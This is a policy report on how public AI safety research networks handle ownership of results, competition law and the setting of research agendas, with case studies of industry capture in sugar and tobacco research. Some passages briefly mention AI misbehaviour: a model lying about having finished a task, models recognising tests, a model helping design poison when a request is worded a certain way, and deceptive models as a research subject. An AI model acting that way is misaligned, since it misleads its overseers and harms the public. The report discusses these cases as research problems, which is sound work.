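The Innovative Medicines Initiative, which the EU and the European pharmaceutical industry set up in 2008, let companies keep more. The EU paid the universities and small firms, while the large companies contributed staff, compounds and data at their own expense. Whoever produced a result owned it. Other partners could use it for research, and so could outsiders after the project ended, on fair terms. But the owner did not have to let anyone turn the result itself into a product. In 2010 the League of European Research Universities complained that the terms favoured industry. Companies, however, contributed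 compounds and data that they would not have given to a body with a no-patent rule.

| Regime | Who owns a result | Who else may use it | Who can delay publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horizon Europe | The partner that produced it | Partners that need it, free or on fair terms | A partner that can show serious harm to its interests |
| NIST consortium (2023 contract) | Nobody, for inventions | Anyone | NIST, with 30 days for trade secrets |
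| Alignment Project | Probably the grant holder | Depends on the funding agreement | Depends on the funding agreement |
| Structural Genomics Consortium | Nobody | Anyone | No company |
| Innovative Medicines Initiative | The partner that produced it | Partners and outside researchers, for research | A partner with a justified objection |

### Which rules suit safety research?

A safety method is more valuable when every lab uses it, which is a strong reason not to grant exclusive licences. Patents are a smaller problem, because AI labs mostly protect their methods by keeping them secret. Labs therefore lose little under a rule against patents, but the rule also achieves little unless the same contract requires them to publish.

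The Structural Genomics Consortium's ownership rules are probably the best fit for a test like the university's. They are harder to apply to a safeguard that works only inside one company's model, because the company would have to reveal parts of the model to publish it. The Innovative Medicines Initiative's terms might be a reasonable compromise for that kind of work. Other researchers could study the safeguard, which the network would otherwise never see, and the company could keep the product.

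Letting labs nominate research problems confidentially could help them avoid embarrassment. A lab that notices its model sometimes lies about having finished a task may not want to announce this, but it could privately propose the problem to a network, whose researchers would look for it in many models and publish what they found. Rivals would not know which lab had asked. The lab would get a solution, but it would have to accept that its own model might appear in the results.

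Labs sometimes publish findings that make them look bad. Anthropic harshly criticized its own model after AISI's testing accident, and AISI published a study of a failure that its own test design had helped cause. In 2025 Anthropic and OpenAI each ran safety tests on the other's public models and published the results, although neither tested the other's unreleased systems. These cases are encouraging, but outsiders would not know about any study that a company quietly blocked. A network could fix this with little effort by publishing a list of its studies when they start, so that people would notice if the results of one never appeared.

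Protein shapes are also rarely dangerous to publish, but some safety results are. Suppose the university finds that the company's model will help design a poison if the user words the request in a certain way. Publishing the wording at once would let anyone use it, but if the university never publishes, other labs will not know to check their own models. A reasonable compromise comes from software security, where Google's Project Zero team normally gives the maker 90 days to fix a flaw before publishing the details. The same approach would work for a closed model, which the company can repair for every user, but not for an open-weight one.

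Researchers can often publish one part of a result and withhold another. For example, a university could describe how its test of AI models works and report the scores, but share the dangerous questions only with labs and public institutes. Publishing the questions could also let developers train their models to pass the test. The scores are usually the safest part to publish, but also the part a company is most likely to want to hide.

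The company whose model did badly should not decide whether a result is too dangerous to publish. A public institute or reviewers with no stake in the model could decide instead, and they should have to justify the decision again after a few months. Horizon Europe's agreement makes an exception for security but largely leaves the partners to work out how to apply it. The NIST consortium keeps national security research in separate groups with extra rules. NIST will decide the requirements for classified and national security work only after the consortium starts, according to PolicyRisk's *NIST Rebrands AI Safety Group and Opens Doors Wider*, so organisations that join early will not know when they sign up what they will be able to publish from that work.

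### When rivals share results

A network that persuades competing labs to share their results may run into competition law. Section 1 of America's Sherman Act bans agreements between companies that restrain trade. Felstead (2025) explains in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* that courts condemn some agreements outright, whatever the motive, including agreements to fix prices, divide up customers or limit output. Courts judge most others by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm.

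Felstead, a lawyer and policy fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, thinks most joint safety research would survive a challenge. The risk depends on what the labs do together:

| What rival labs do | Legal risk in the United States |
|---|---|
| Test each other's models | Low |
| Tell each other about accidents and near misses | Low |
| Build a model together for safety research | Low |
| Swap release dates or pricing plans along with safety data | Serious |
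| Agree not to sell their safest models below a certain price | Very high, even if the money pays for safety work |
| Agree to pause development if a model fails a test | Very high |
| Pause because a law requires it | None |

The difficult cases are safety results that reveal business plans. If one lab lets another test an unreleased model, the tester learns roughly how good the model is and may guess when it will go on sale. Labs can reduce this risk by sending only the safety data, or by limiting access to a few named researchers who have no part in commercial decisions.

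Labs that want more protection can use the US National Cooperative Research and Production Act of 1993, which covers joint research under a contract, including experiments, testing and the exchange of research data. Courts must judge such research under the rule of reason. Partners that notify the government of their venture also limit the damages they might have to pay. A company that breaks the Sherman Act normally owes three times the harm it caused, so if an agreement cost customers $100 million, the company could owe $300 million, while a registered research venture would owe $100 million. The law does not protect labs that agree on how to market a product, and Felstead thinks it would probably not cover an agreement to pause.

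The EU exempts many joint research agreements from its ban on deals between competitors, but generally only if all the partners get full access to the final results. Competitors also lose the automatic exemption if their combined market share is above 25 percent, and a group of leading labs could easily exceed that. Even so, a network that gives every member the results is in a much better legal position than one that lets a single company keep them.

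Labs may avoid lawful cooperation because they cannot be sure what competition law allows. The American competition agencies, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Department of Justice, published guidelines on cooperation between competitors in 2000 and withdrew them in December 2024. The guidelines included "safety zones", such as one for research partners who faced at least three similar independent research efforts. There are so few frontier labs that this zone might not have covered them anyway. In 2026 the agencies asked the public what new guidelines should include, and listed information and data sharing as a possible topic.

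A company can ask the agencies about a particular plan in advance, but the answer often takes months, according to Just Security, an online journal of law and security policy. That is too slow for labs that have just discovered an attack. The journal's example is distillation, in which someone trains a model on the outputs of a better one. In the journal's view, fear of competition law has kept American labs from responding together when foreign rivals distill their models. The labs share some information through the Frontier Model Forum, but SpaceXAI and the smaller companies are not members.

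In September 2026 four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google, accusing them of agreeing to slow down the improvement of their products at the expense of paying subscribers, as Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026) reports. The case shows why the labs' lawyers are nervous. The plaintiffs rely almost entirely on what executives said in public, according to Stan's *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (2026), and have no leaked documents. Dario Amodei of Anthropic had written that some safety conversations would need a narrow waiver from competition law. Two days later Sam Altman said that OpenAI did not intend to wait for one. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's remark as evidence that the companies knew the risk, and Altman's as evidence that they went ahead anyway.

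The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake, and the case is about slowing down rather than sharing research. But the case could discourage research networks. If asking whether something is legal can later count against a company, its lawyers may tell its scientists not to ask, and the scientists may avoid joint projects that would have been lawful.

Congress could reduce the uncertainty by protecting only the exchange of safety information, as it did for cyber threats in 2015. In July 2026 Senators Adam Schiff and Jim Banks introduced the *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (U.S. Senate, 2026), which would settle how competition law applies when companies share information about the risks of frontier models. Schiff's office, in *Sens. Schiff and Banks, Reps. Latta and Whitesides Introduce Bipartisan Bill* (2026), presents the bill mainly as a defence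 against distillation and other foreign attacks. Gold's *Senators sought to add AI antitrust exemption to defense bill* (2026) reports that senators also tried to put a narrow antitrust exemption for AI companies into the annual defence bill.

The companies have damaged the case for this modest change by asking for a much larger one, a broad antitrust exemption that would let them slow development together. The Trump administration called the request "moat-digging", meaning that the big labs wanted to keep out smaller rivals, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubts the companies are sincere in asking for both more safety rules and an exemption.

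For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, asked a panel of competition experts whether labs that agree to slow or coordinate new releases need special protection. Most of them also opposed a broad exemption, though many wanted the agencies to issue guidance. One pointed out that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another doubted that the agencies may weigh safety against competition, and cited the Supreme Court's 1978 decision on the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public, but the court refused to consider that argument.

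The engineers' case is a serious obstacle for labs that want to agree on a slowdown, but much less of one for labs that share research. Better tests and fewer accidents make for better products, which lawyers can defend as a benefit to competition. Evan Miller of the law firm Vinson & Elkins makes a similar point in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, and thinks the companies already have more room for joint safety work than the argument about a waiver suggests.

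A public body acting as a go-between can reduce the risk further. AISI dealt with Anthropic and OpenAI separately before comparing eight of their models, so neither company had to show its models to the other. Similarly, the NIST contract does not require members to reveal their secrets to each other. The public body has to be careful about what it passes on, because competitors can also break the law by coordinating through a go-between.

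A network also has to be careful about what it asks the labs to do with the results. In a 2023 proposal that Felstead discusses, one auditor would test every lab's models, and if any failed, all the labs would pause similar work and stop publishing research on it. Felstead thinks a court might treat this as an illegal limit on output, because one company's failure would stop its rivals from selling. An independent auditor with objective tests would make the plan easier to defend, but it would still carry legal risk. A government that wants the labs to pause together would do better to require it by law.

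## Who chooses what gets studied

European Commission officials write calls for research after hearing from an association of companies and scientists, and the consortium that wins a call then writes its own more detailed agenda. In Britain, AISI's scientists wrote the list of topics for the Alignment Project. At NIST, members discuss the work, and a government manager decides what will be done.

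### Officials write the call

The Commission publishes Horizon Europe's calls in work programmes that each cover about two years. It consults on AI with the AI, Data and Robotics Association (ADRA), with which it has a formal public-private partnership. Five European organisations founded ADRA in 2021: BDVA and euRobotics, which have many industrial members, and EurAI, ELLIS and CLAIRE, which represent researchers. CLAIRE has since become CAIRNE, whose leaders want an AI research centre modelled closely on CERN.

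ADRA gathers priorities from its members and writes them into a long-term agenda, which its delegates discuss with Commission officials on the partnership's board. The officials then draft the calls for proposals, and they are free to ignore ADRA's priorities. Delegates from the member states vote on the draft before the Commission adopts it, but ADRA has no vote. Independent experts later score the proposals.

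The five founders had already published a joint research, innovation and deployment agenda in 2020. Much of it concerns getting AI into use, through skills, shared data and places to test new products. Safety appears mainly as something that makes people willing to buy and use AI.

The procedure works badly when the field changes unexpectedly. ELSA, the Network of Excellence on secure and safe AI, came out of a 2021 call for proposals. It started work in September 2022, two months before OpenAI released ChatGPT.

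People who advise on funding calls can also win them. ELLIS, a network of machine learning researchers, helped write the 2020 agenda, and ELSA builds on the ELLIS network. This overlap is hard to avoid in a field with few experts, and independent reviewers chose the winning proposal. Still, researchers have more influence over the EU's topics than the formal procedure suggests.

### ELSA writes its own agenda

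The Commission asked for a network on secure and safe AI and left the details to the winners, who set them out in ELSA's *Facing the Grand Challenges of Secure and Safe AI* (2023). This 52-page research agenda came out about a year into the project and has three main parts, which ELSA calls grand challenges.

| Grand challenge | What the researchers want | Where they test it |
|---|---|---|
| Technical robustness and safety | Models that keep working under attack, with proofs where possible | Self-driving cars, cybersecurity |
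| Robust private collaborative learning | Organisations that train a model together without exposing personal data | Health, robotics, document processing |
| Human agency and oversight | Models that people can understand and control | Robotics, media |

ELSA wants researchers to define a threat before they claim a defence against it. If several hospitals train a shared model, for example, the researchers must first state whether they are defending against a partner hospital that tries to learn about the others' patients or against someone who feeds in false records, because a method that stops one may not stop the other.

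They then check privacy in two ways. The first is a formal guarantee called differential privacy, which limits how much any one person's data can affect the result of training. In its basic form, adding or removing one patient's record can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε, where ε is a number the researchers choose. If ε is 0.1, the probability can rise by at most about 10.5 percent. The second is to attack the model and see what leaks. The actual leak lies between the lower limit shown by a successful attack and the upper limit set by the guarantee.

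ELSA had less freedom over its subjects than over its methods. In 2019 an expert group advising the Commission published seven requirements for trustworthy AI. The first three were human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, and privacy, and ELSA's three challenges match them closely. ELSA's agenda presents the group's work as the European vision that the network wants to serve.

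A consortium that writes its own agenda can adapt it without waiting for the next funding call. ELSA's members added a case study on large language models, which had become far more important since they applied for the grant, but it takes up only four of the agenda's 52 pages. No heading in the agenda deals with models that deceive their developers or help someone make a biological weapon, though both were prominent worries at the Bletchley summit two months later. ELSA also spread its work over six fields of application, roughly what one would expect from 26 members who each had a speciality.

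### AISI's scientists write the list

AISI's researchers chose much more unusual topics for the Alignment Project. Their list includes interpretability and AI monitoring, which many safety researchers would expect, but also computational complexity, game theory and cognitive science.

The interest in complexity theory comes from work that theorists have done since the 1980s on how a checker with little computing power can catch a much stronger party in a lie. Geoffrey Irving, AISI's chief scientist, applied the idea to AI in a 2018 paper with Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, which proposed debate as a way to supervise systems that know more than their judges. They showed that in an idealised setting, a judge who listens to two perfect debaters can settle problems that are probably far too hard for the judge alone. Real debaters are imperfect and judges get confused, so it makes sense to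 ask theorists which results still hold without those assumptions.

An association that has to satisfy hundreds of members would be unlikely to put that question in a call. AISI's method lets a few people who know the field well target a specific gap. It is also quick, with six weeks between the launch and the deadline for applications.

The drawback is that the programme inherits the same few people's blind spots. Reviewers score each proposal for relevance, so an applicant with a good idea outside the list starts at a disadvantage. AISI's scientists were also well placed to notice that the labs were already taking up model organisms. They may have thought the topic needed independent work anyway, but the list would be more convincing if AISI had explained which topics it expected the labs to cover and why it still wanted to fund them.

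### NIST hears members and decides

The NIST consortium started work in January 2024 with five working groups. They covered risk management for generative AI, synthetic content such as deepfakes, capability evaluations, red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), and safety and security. Members, who paid $1,000 a year, could argue for their priorities in the groups, but NIST's consortium manager made the final decisions.

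The consortium had more than 290 members when it first met in person in December 2024, according to NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting*. Members presented a template that companies could use to report how they manage risks, ways to test whether a model helps people misuse chemistry or biology, and an assessment of safeguards against deliberate misuse. NIST had closed the consortium to new members and expected to reopen it in 2025, but its first review of new applicants was not due until June 2026.

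It is hard to judge how much the consortium achieved in that first year. FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* criticizes NIST for never sharing records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments. That is slightly too harsh, since NIST did describe the December meeting. However, the description mostly lists subjects and contains few findings.

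### How the consortium's purpose changed

On 23 January 2025, three days after taking office, President Trump signed an executive order on removing barriers to American leadership in AI. In March, Wired reported that NIST had sent members a revised contract that removed requests for expertise in AI safety, responsible AI and AI fairness, and dropped work on labelling synthetic content and tracing its origins. NIST now asked members to prioritise reducing "ideological bias", and asked one group to build testing tools that would strengthen America's position in AI. A month later, Whitford (2025) reported in *Trump's US AI priorities highlight messy interplay of science, politics* that the directive on ideological bias had begun to reach government scientists and their outside partners.

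When the American institute became CAISI in June, the government made it industry's main point of contact for testing, according to NIST (2025). The AI Action Plan, released in July, has more than 90 recommendations. Over 25 of them name NIST, including one for NIST to convene the consortium to develop a measurement science that promotes AI development. In a March 2026 presentation, NIST listed a "re-envisioned" consortium among the products that would "advance Administration priorities".

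When NIST renamed the consortium on 29 May 2026, it therefore made official a change that had started more than a year earlier. In the formal notice, NIST (2026) called this the consortium's "refocused direction". The six new task groups partly overlap with the five old ones:

| Working group in 2024 | Closest task group in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Risk management for generative AI | Tools for assessing the risks and impacts of AI |
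| Synthetic content | None |
| Capability evaluations | Evaluation and measurement methods; draft standards for testing |
| Red-teaming | None, though the group with the intelligence agency IARPA studies susceptibility to attack |
| Safety and security | Chemical and biological security |
| None | Templates for documenting data, models and tests |

Some of what NIST dropped has come back. According to PolicyRisk, the areas where NIST wants to apply the work include health care, agriculture, law enforcement, high-security data centres and authenticating digital content, which is close to a subject it cut in 2025. Under the Action Plan, NIST is to remove references to misinformation from its main guide to managing AI risks, but the group with IARPA still studies it. Topics seem to survive more easily when another part of the government wants the results.

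NIST has not restored safety and fairness to the list of skills it looks for in new members. In 2023 it wanted members to help "enable safe and trustworthy AI". In the invitation it updated on 20 October 2026, it asks for models, data and products that "enable super intelligence systems development". "Super intelligence" has replaced "AI" almost everywhere on the page, so NIST now asks for experts in "Super Intelligence Metrology". This change is probably just relabelling, since psychometrics, economic analysis and interpretability are still on the list. The loss of the word "safety" matters more, because it affects which specialists think the invitation is meant for them.

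### What has happened since August

Outsiders can't easily tell whether the consortium's work resumed in August as planned, because NIST gives only members the full list of activities, with their goals and outcomes, and members may say very little in public.

The consortium's membership list has become much shorter. NIST counted more than 290 organisations in March 2026 and more than 280 in May, but the list it updated on 20 October has 190 names, including a few universities that appear twice. Only seven of the 22 members under the letter A in the first list, from NIST (2024), remain. Those no longer listed include Accenture, the chip maker AMD, the technology institute of the AFL-CIO, the main American trade union federation, and the Allen Institute for AI, whose open models are among the most useful for outside researchers.

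NIST has not explained the drop. Some organisations may have objected to the amendment, but mundane reasons are at least as likely. NIST sent draft amendments only to members whose contracts were still active, and told those who had not received one to check their inboxes. Some organisations probably decided that a group that had been quiet for over a year was not worth another legal review.

The membership list still includes Black in AI, Queer in AI and the National Fair Housing Alliance, which campaigns against housing discrimination, so it doesn't look like a purge of critics. It also includes Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and SpaceXAI. Members who disliked the new direction could leave without losing a grant, because they never had one. But a university that leaves gives up its chance to comment on early drafts of standards, and NIST can carry on without it.

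### The government's reasons and its critics

The government has a straightforward legal case for setting research priorities. Congress gave NIST a role in AI research through the National Artificial Intelligence Initiative Act of 2020, and a president may decide, within the law, what a federal laboratory does. Voters can also remove a president, but not a consortium manager or the members who would otherwise set the priorities.

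The government also argues that better measurement would speed up adoption, because hospitals and factories hesitate to use AI when they cannot tell whether it works. NIST presents the new task groups as a way to develop such evaluations. The administration thinks earlier work on fairness imposed a political agenda on AI systems, and the January order called for systems free of ideological bias.

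Whitford notes that NIST has long guarded its reputation as an apolitical body. Critics reply that people outside the United States, or in the other party, may discount its tests if its priorities change with each election. They also point to the people the dropped work was meant to protect. A researcher who worked with the American institute told Wired that neglecting these problems could let products discriminate by income or race without anyone checking.

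Fortune (2025) also pointed out that the government was preparing to cut the American institute's staff only weeks after Howard Lutnick, the new Commerce Secretary, had praised NIST's AI scientists at his confirmation hearing.

The government's strongest argument is that it has the right to set priorities, which critics mostly don't dispute. Its reason for dropping fairness is much weaker, because researchers can test for racial and political bias in the same way. They can send a model two loan applications that differ only in the applicant's name, or two essay requests that differ only in the politician's party, and compare the answers. Measuring political bias did not require NIST to stop measuring racial bias.

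The consortium published so little before 2025 that the critics cannot show how much useful work on fairness or safety the change ended.

### How quickly a funder can change course

The NIST consortium shows that the government can redirect a public network at least as thoroughly as companies, which many people worry will steer such networks toward their own interests. The revised contracts came less than two months after the executive order. Members had no vote and could only sign or leave.

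British ministers have similar power over AISI, because they created it and no law fixes its purpose. When the government renamed the institute in February 2025, it said the institute would no longer focus on bias or AI-driven disinformation. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) counts two shifts in the institute's mandate within 15 months, and argues that excluding bias and discrimination raises the question of whose concerns the institute serves.

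Peter Kyle, then the technology secretary, insisted that the institute's work would not change. He was partly right, since AISI went on to publish experiments on how chatbots persuade people, a subject close to disinformation. But AISI's scientists wrote their list for the Alignment Project after the new remit was in place, and the list does not include fairness.

The Commission has less room to do this while a project is running. The grant agreement sets out a Network of Excellence's tasks, and both sides must normally agree to change them. A new Commission that disliked ELSA's work on human oversight would have had to wait for the grant to end and then write a different call. This protects researchers from sudden political changes, but it can also leave the EU with an outdated plan for years.

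### What each agenda includes

The networks define their subject differently, as the headings of their published agendas show. NIST appears twice in the table because it kept the same method of choosing topics when the government changed.

| Topic | ELSA, 2023 | Alignment Project, 2025 | NIST, 2024 | NIST, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Resistance to attacks | Grand challenge | Minor topic | Working group | Part of one group |
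| Privacy | Grand challenge | No heading | No group | Part of one group |
| Interpretability | Topic | Topic | Skill NIST asked for | Skill NIST asks for |
| Deceptive or misaligned models | No heading | Main subject | No group | No group |
| Chemical and biological misuse | No heading | No heading | Topic | Task group |
| Fairness | Minor topic | No heading | Skill NIST asked for | Gone from the list |

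Officials and consortia in the EU favour problems in products people already use, such as cars and medical systems. AISI's scientists favour theory and the dangers of future models. As a measurement laboratory, NIST worked mainly on testing and standards under both presidents, so the change of government affected the purpose of the tests more than the type of work.

The Alignment Project is the only network in the table with deceptive models as a main subject. If it does not run again, no network in the table will focus on them, although AISI will continue its own research on the problem.

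Fairness has become a lower priority, and some critics blame the whole field of AI safety. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) argues that frontier labs, government institutes and non-profits decide which harms count as safety problems, and that they leave out harm to Black people. Silva used language models to sort 69,290 papers from ten leading conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety papers grew from 0.5 percent of the total to 6.4 percent, or from about 35 a year to about 1,300. Only 11 percent of the safety papers mentioned harms that affect society directly, compared with 78 percent of papers on AI ethics.

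That last comparison is less striking than it looks because each paper could go into only one category, and the definition of ethics research already included harms such as discrimination. A paper on racist hiring software would therefore almost always count as ethics research, however dangerous the software was. Silva's narrower finding is more reliable. Of 2,182 safety papers, 8 mentioned race in the title or abstract, and none named Black communities.

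Those few papers leave a gap, because safety measures can themselves cause racial harm. Researchers have known since 2019 that some filters for abusive language wrongly flag African American English more often than other English. A lab that installs such a filter to make its chatbot safer makes it worse for millions of people. Work on fixing the filter would fit easily into ELSA's agenda, but researchers would have to argue for including it at AISI or NIST.

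## How members gain influence and what limits it

The US government changed the purpose of the NIST consortium openly, through an executive order and a new contract. Companies that want to steer a public programme rarely need to be so open. They can lend a model, pay part of the cost or suggest a topic, and outsiders may never notice that the programme has changed.

A company has captured a decision if the decision serves the company at the public's expense and the decision-makers chose it because of something the company could give or withhold, such as money, a job or access to a model. The second condition separates capture from expertise. Suppose an engineer from a frontier lab tells a committee that a proposed test won't work because models can recognise it. If the committee checks the argument and drops the test, the engineer has supplied expertise, even if the lab wanted the test dropped.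 If the committee drops the test because it fears the lab will stop lending its models, the lab has got its way by pressure, whether or not the engineer was right.

A lawful change of government policy is different from capture, unless a company talked the minister into it by the same means.

Researchers also have interests of their own, and someone who has spent ten years on interpretability will probably recommend more of it. *Why Having a (Nonfinancial) Interest Is Not a Conflict of Interest* distinguishes this from a financial interest, because everyone brings a background and opinions to a committee, while company funding amplifies only the interests that match the sponsor's.

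Capture is hard to prove because nobody can observe what the programme would have done without the company. The best evidence comes from older industries whose internal documents later became public.

### How the sugar industry helped write a research programme

In 1966 the US National Institute of Dental Research began planning a programme to wipe out tooth decay within ten years. This was a problem for sugar companies, whose research foundation had known since at least 1950 that sugar damaged teeth. *Sugar Industry Influence on the Scientific Agenda* (Kearns, Glantz and Schmidt, 2015) reconstructs the industry's response from 319 documents in the papers of a chemist who had advised it.

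The industry promoted ways of preventing tooth decay that would let people eat as much sugar as before, rather than disputing the evidence. Together with chocolate and sweet makers, it paid for a British laboratory to work on an enzyme that breaks up dental plaque and a vaccine against decay. In October 1969 it also convened its own panel of experts. The public institute's nine-member steering committee was discussing research priorities that same month, and eight of its members sat on the industry's panel. The ninth, Robert Fitzgerald, had done research that identified ordinary sugar as the worst cause of decay.

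Late that year the industry sent the institute a report on research priorities. The institute's first call for proposals, issued in 1971, incorporated 78 percent of the report. Kearns and colleagues compared the two documents line by line and found that 110 of the 274 lines describing priorities in the call came from the industry's text, about a third of them word for word.

The call left out a standard test to rank foods by how much tooth decay they cause. The institute's experts had discussed such a test in March 1970, and nobody had argued against it, but the institute only began to develop one in 1977. A year later, American regulators proposed to restrict advertising of harmful snacks to children. The proposal failed mainly because of lobbying, but also because there was no standard test.

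An AI company could benefit from a missing test in the same way. If a network never develops a measure of how dependent people become on chatbots, a regulator has little to base a rule on, even though the network has published nothing false.

Kearns and colleagues cannot show that the institute would have chosen differently without the industry. One of the institute's senior scientists had told the industry a month before the panel met that cutting sugar consumption was not practical as a public health measure, so the two sides may already have agreed. The documents also come from a single collection, and the researchers could not interview the people involved. Some of the industry's suggestions were good. Fluoride treatments and dental sealants were the programme's main successes, while the enzyme failed in people. The public still had no way of knowing who had drafted so much of the call.

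Anyone could easily run a similar check today by comparing the priorities that ADRA, the European AI association, sends to the European Commission with the text of the Horizon Europe calls that follow. A large overlap would show where to look for capture but would not prove it, since officials also copy good ideas.

### What sponsors choose to study

The sugar industry may be unusual, because researchers tend to write about the most scandalous cases. Alice Fabbri and colleagues searched for all the studies on how company money affects the choice of research questions. They found 36, covering industries such as tobacco, medicines, food, mining and alcohol, according to the University of Sydney's *Why industry influence on research agendas must be addressed* (2018).

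Nineteen of the studies compared research topics by sponsor and found that companies favour products and processes they can sell. Drug companies, for example, pay for research on drugs and devices, and food companies study single nutrients that they can add to a product and advertise. Another seven used internal documents to show how companies reshaped whole fields to support their legal and political positions. In the other ten, researchers described their experience. They were generally aware of the risk but disagreed about how much say companies should have, and those who accepted company money tended to object less to company influence.

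The nineteen comparisons each cover a single point in time, so it is hard to tell whether companies change what scientists study or choose scientists who already study what companies like. The result for a public network is much the same, because in both cases company money adds to research on the topics companies prefer.

Fabbri and colleagues also examined projects sponsored by food companies. *The intersections of industry with the health research enterprise* reports that about 40 percent of these dealt with lack of exercise and only 10 percent with highly processed food. Only Coca-Cola and a cocoa research centre run by Mars had published enough detail for the analysis, so the figures cover two relatively open sponsors, and others may be better or worse.

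*Whose shoulders is health research standing on* reports that some studies conclude that working with companies skews university research, while others find no significant skew. Much of this work relies on interviews or surveys, which can miss influence that the researchers being questioned haven't noticed.

### The tobacco companies' research council

In 1954 the heads of the largest American cigarette companies set up a research committee that later became the Council for Tobacco Research. John Hill, the head of a public relations firm, had convinced them that supporting science would serve them better than shunning it, because they could use it to spread doubt, according to *Activity of the Tobacco Industry in Research and Scientific Literature*.

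On paper, the council had good safeguards. A board of outside scientists rated the applications, and the scientific director closely followed its advice. The council spent about $317 million, mostly on 1,335 grants, and its researchers published at least 6,400 papers, many in leading journals. These figures come from the *Joint Defendants' Direct Examination of Harmon McAllister, Ph.D*, in which a former scientific director testified for the tobacco companies. They leave out the projects that the companies' lawyers arranged.

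Tobacco companies benefited from the council's grants even though the grants did not turn scientists into defenders of smoking. Time's *Smoke Gets In Their Eyes* reported a survey of scientists the council had funded, in which 93 percent strongly believed that smoking causes most lung cancer deaths. *Tobacco industry scientific advisors* (Warner, 1991) reports that knowledgeable observers saw the whole programme as a way to make the public think the dangers of smoking were still in doubt. The scientists on the board never publicly contradicted the industry, and their presence made the programme look respectable.

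In the 1970s and 1980s, cigarette company lawyers bypassed the board and gave "special project" grants to scientists whose work might help in court or before Congress, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Favored Scientists Got Cigarette Firm Funding* (1994). When the council turned down Henry Rothschild of Louisiana State University in 1981, the lawyers paid for his research instead. Rothschild later testified to Congress for the industry, but told the newspaper that there had been no restrictions on his findings and no quid pro quo.

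In 1978 Ernest Pepples, the top lawyer at the cigarette maker Brown & Williamson, explained why the companies wanted an outside body to do research. They needed to know the science, but bad results from their own laboratories could be used against them in a lawsuit. The council sometimes funded work that its sponsors disliked. In 1977 Pepples was alarmed to learn that it was paying for tests that exposed mice to condensed tobacco smoke.

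*Lawyer control of the tobacco industry's external research program* (1995), which draws on the industry's internal documents, concludes that scientific merit played little role in the choice of outside projects. That is probably truer of the lawyers' projects than of the grants the board reviewed. A 1998 legal settlement forced the council to dissolve, and a 2006 court ruling barred American tobacco companies from rebuilding it, according to *Seeking to be seen as legitimate members of the scientific community*.

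Unlike cigarette companies, which could only lose sales from an honest answer about smoking, AI labs benefit when their models behave well. Several of their leaders also say publicly that AI could be catastrophic. The labs' interests differ from the public's on narrower matters, such as how fast to release new models and who should pay when one causes harm.

Pepples' reasoning could even benefit the public. A lab that fears how building a deceptive model would look in court has a reason to pay a university to build one instead. This is useful as long as the lab cannot stop the university from publishing.

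### How carmakers and a regulator shared an institute

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the motor industry set up the Health Effects Institute in Boston in 1980 to produce research on vehicle exhaust that both sides could trust. Each pays roughly half of the institute's core budget. One committee of independent scientists chooses and oversees the studies. A separate committee, which has no part in choosing them, reviews each finished study, and the institute publishes both the study and the review, whatever the result.

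In the 1990s two large American studies linked fine particles in the air to early death, and the EPA relied on them when it set a new limit in 1997. Industry groups attacked the studies and demanded the data, which included confidential health records. The researchers instead gave the data to the institute, which picked a new team to repeat the analysis. In the first study, the original analysis found that death rates were 26 percent higher in the dirtiest city than in the cleanest, and the new team got 28 percent. In the second study, the original figure was 17 percent and the new one was 18 percent. The institute published the results in 2000, although they strengthened the case for rules that its industrial sponsors would have to pay for.

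An AI network could copy the two committees and the duty to publish fairly easily. But the institute has two advantages that an AI network might lack. Scientists can buy a car or sample the air on any street, so carmakers cannot stop a study just by refusing to cooperate. And the institute's two sponsors want different things, because one regulates the other. If a government is as keen on rapid AI progress as the labs are, paying half the budget will not offset the labs' influence.

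### Drug companies with half the votes

The European Commission and EFPIA, the drug companies' association, each had half the votes on the board of the Innovative Medicines Initiative, so neither could approve a topic alone. In 2020 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and Global Health Advocates, accused the companies of using this position to steer public money towards their commercial priorities. Their best-known example was a 2017 Commission proposal for research on preparing for epidemics, which the companies declined.

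The initiative's defenders pointed to its work on infectious diseases, including a large Ebola programme and a project on diseases that spread from animals to people. This work weakens the claim that companies ignored infectious diseases, but it does not explain why the Commission's proposal failed. The critics could not show that the proposed research would have brought Covid vaccines sooner.

Taking away the companies' votes might have changed little. The companies contributed staff, compounds and data, so a topic that none of them wanted to work on would have been hard to pursue even if officials had approved it. An AI network that relies on labs to lend their models would have the same problem.

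### The evidence on AI companies

In *The Grey Hoodie Project* (2021), Mohamed and Moustafa Abdalla argue that large technology companies use grants as the tobacco industry did, to look responsible, influence research questions and find sympathetic academics. They examined the funding of computer science professors at four leading North American universities and found that more than half of those whose funding they could trace had received money from large technology companies.

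The funding figure is good evidence that universities depend on these companies. The argument about motives is more speculative, because Abdalla and Abdalla had no evidence comparable to the tobacco memos, and a company that only wanted better computer science would fund many of the same professors.

Careers also tie researchers and officials to the labs. In a 2023 article in *Science*, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported that about 70 percent of new AI PhDs went into industry in 2020, up from 21 percent in 2004. A young researcher on a public grant therefore has a reason not to annoy the labs, and so does an official at a public institute who might want to work for one. AISI has also recruited from the labs, which brings knowledge into government. It is unclear how often the prospect of a job changes what anyone writes.

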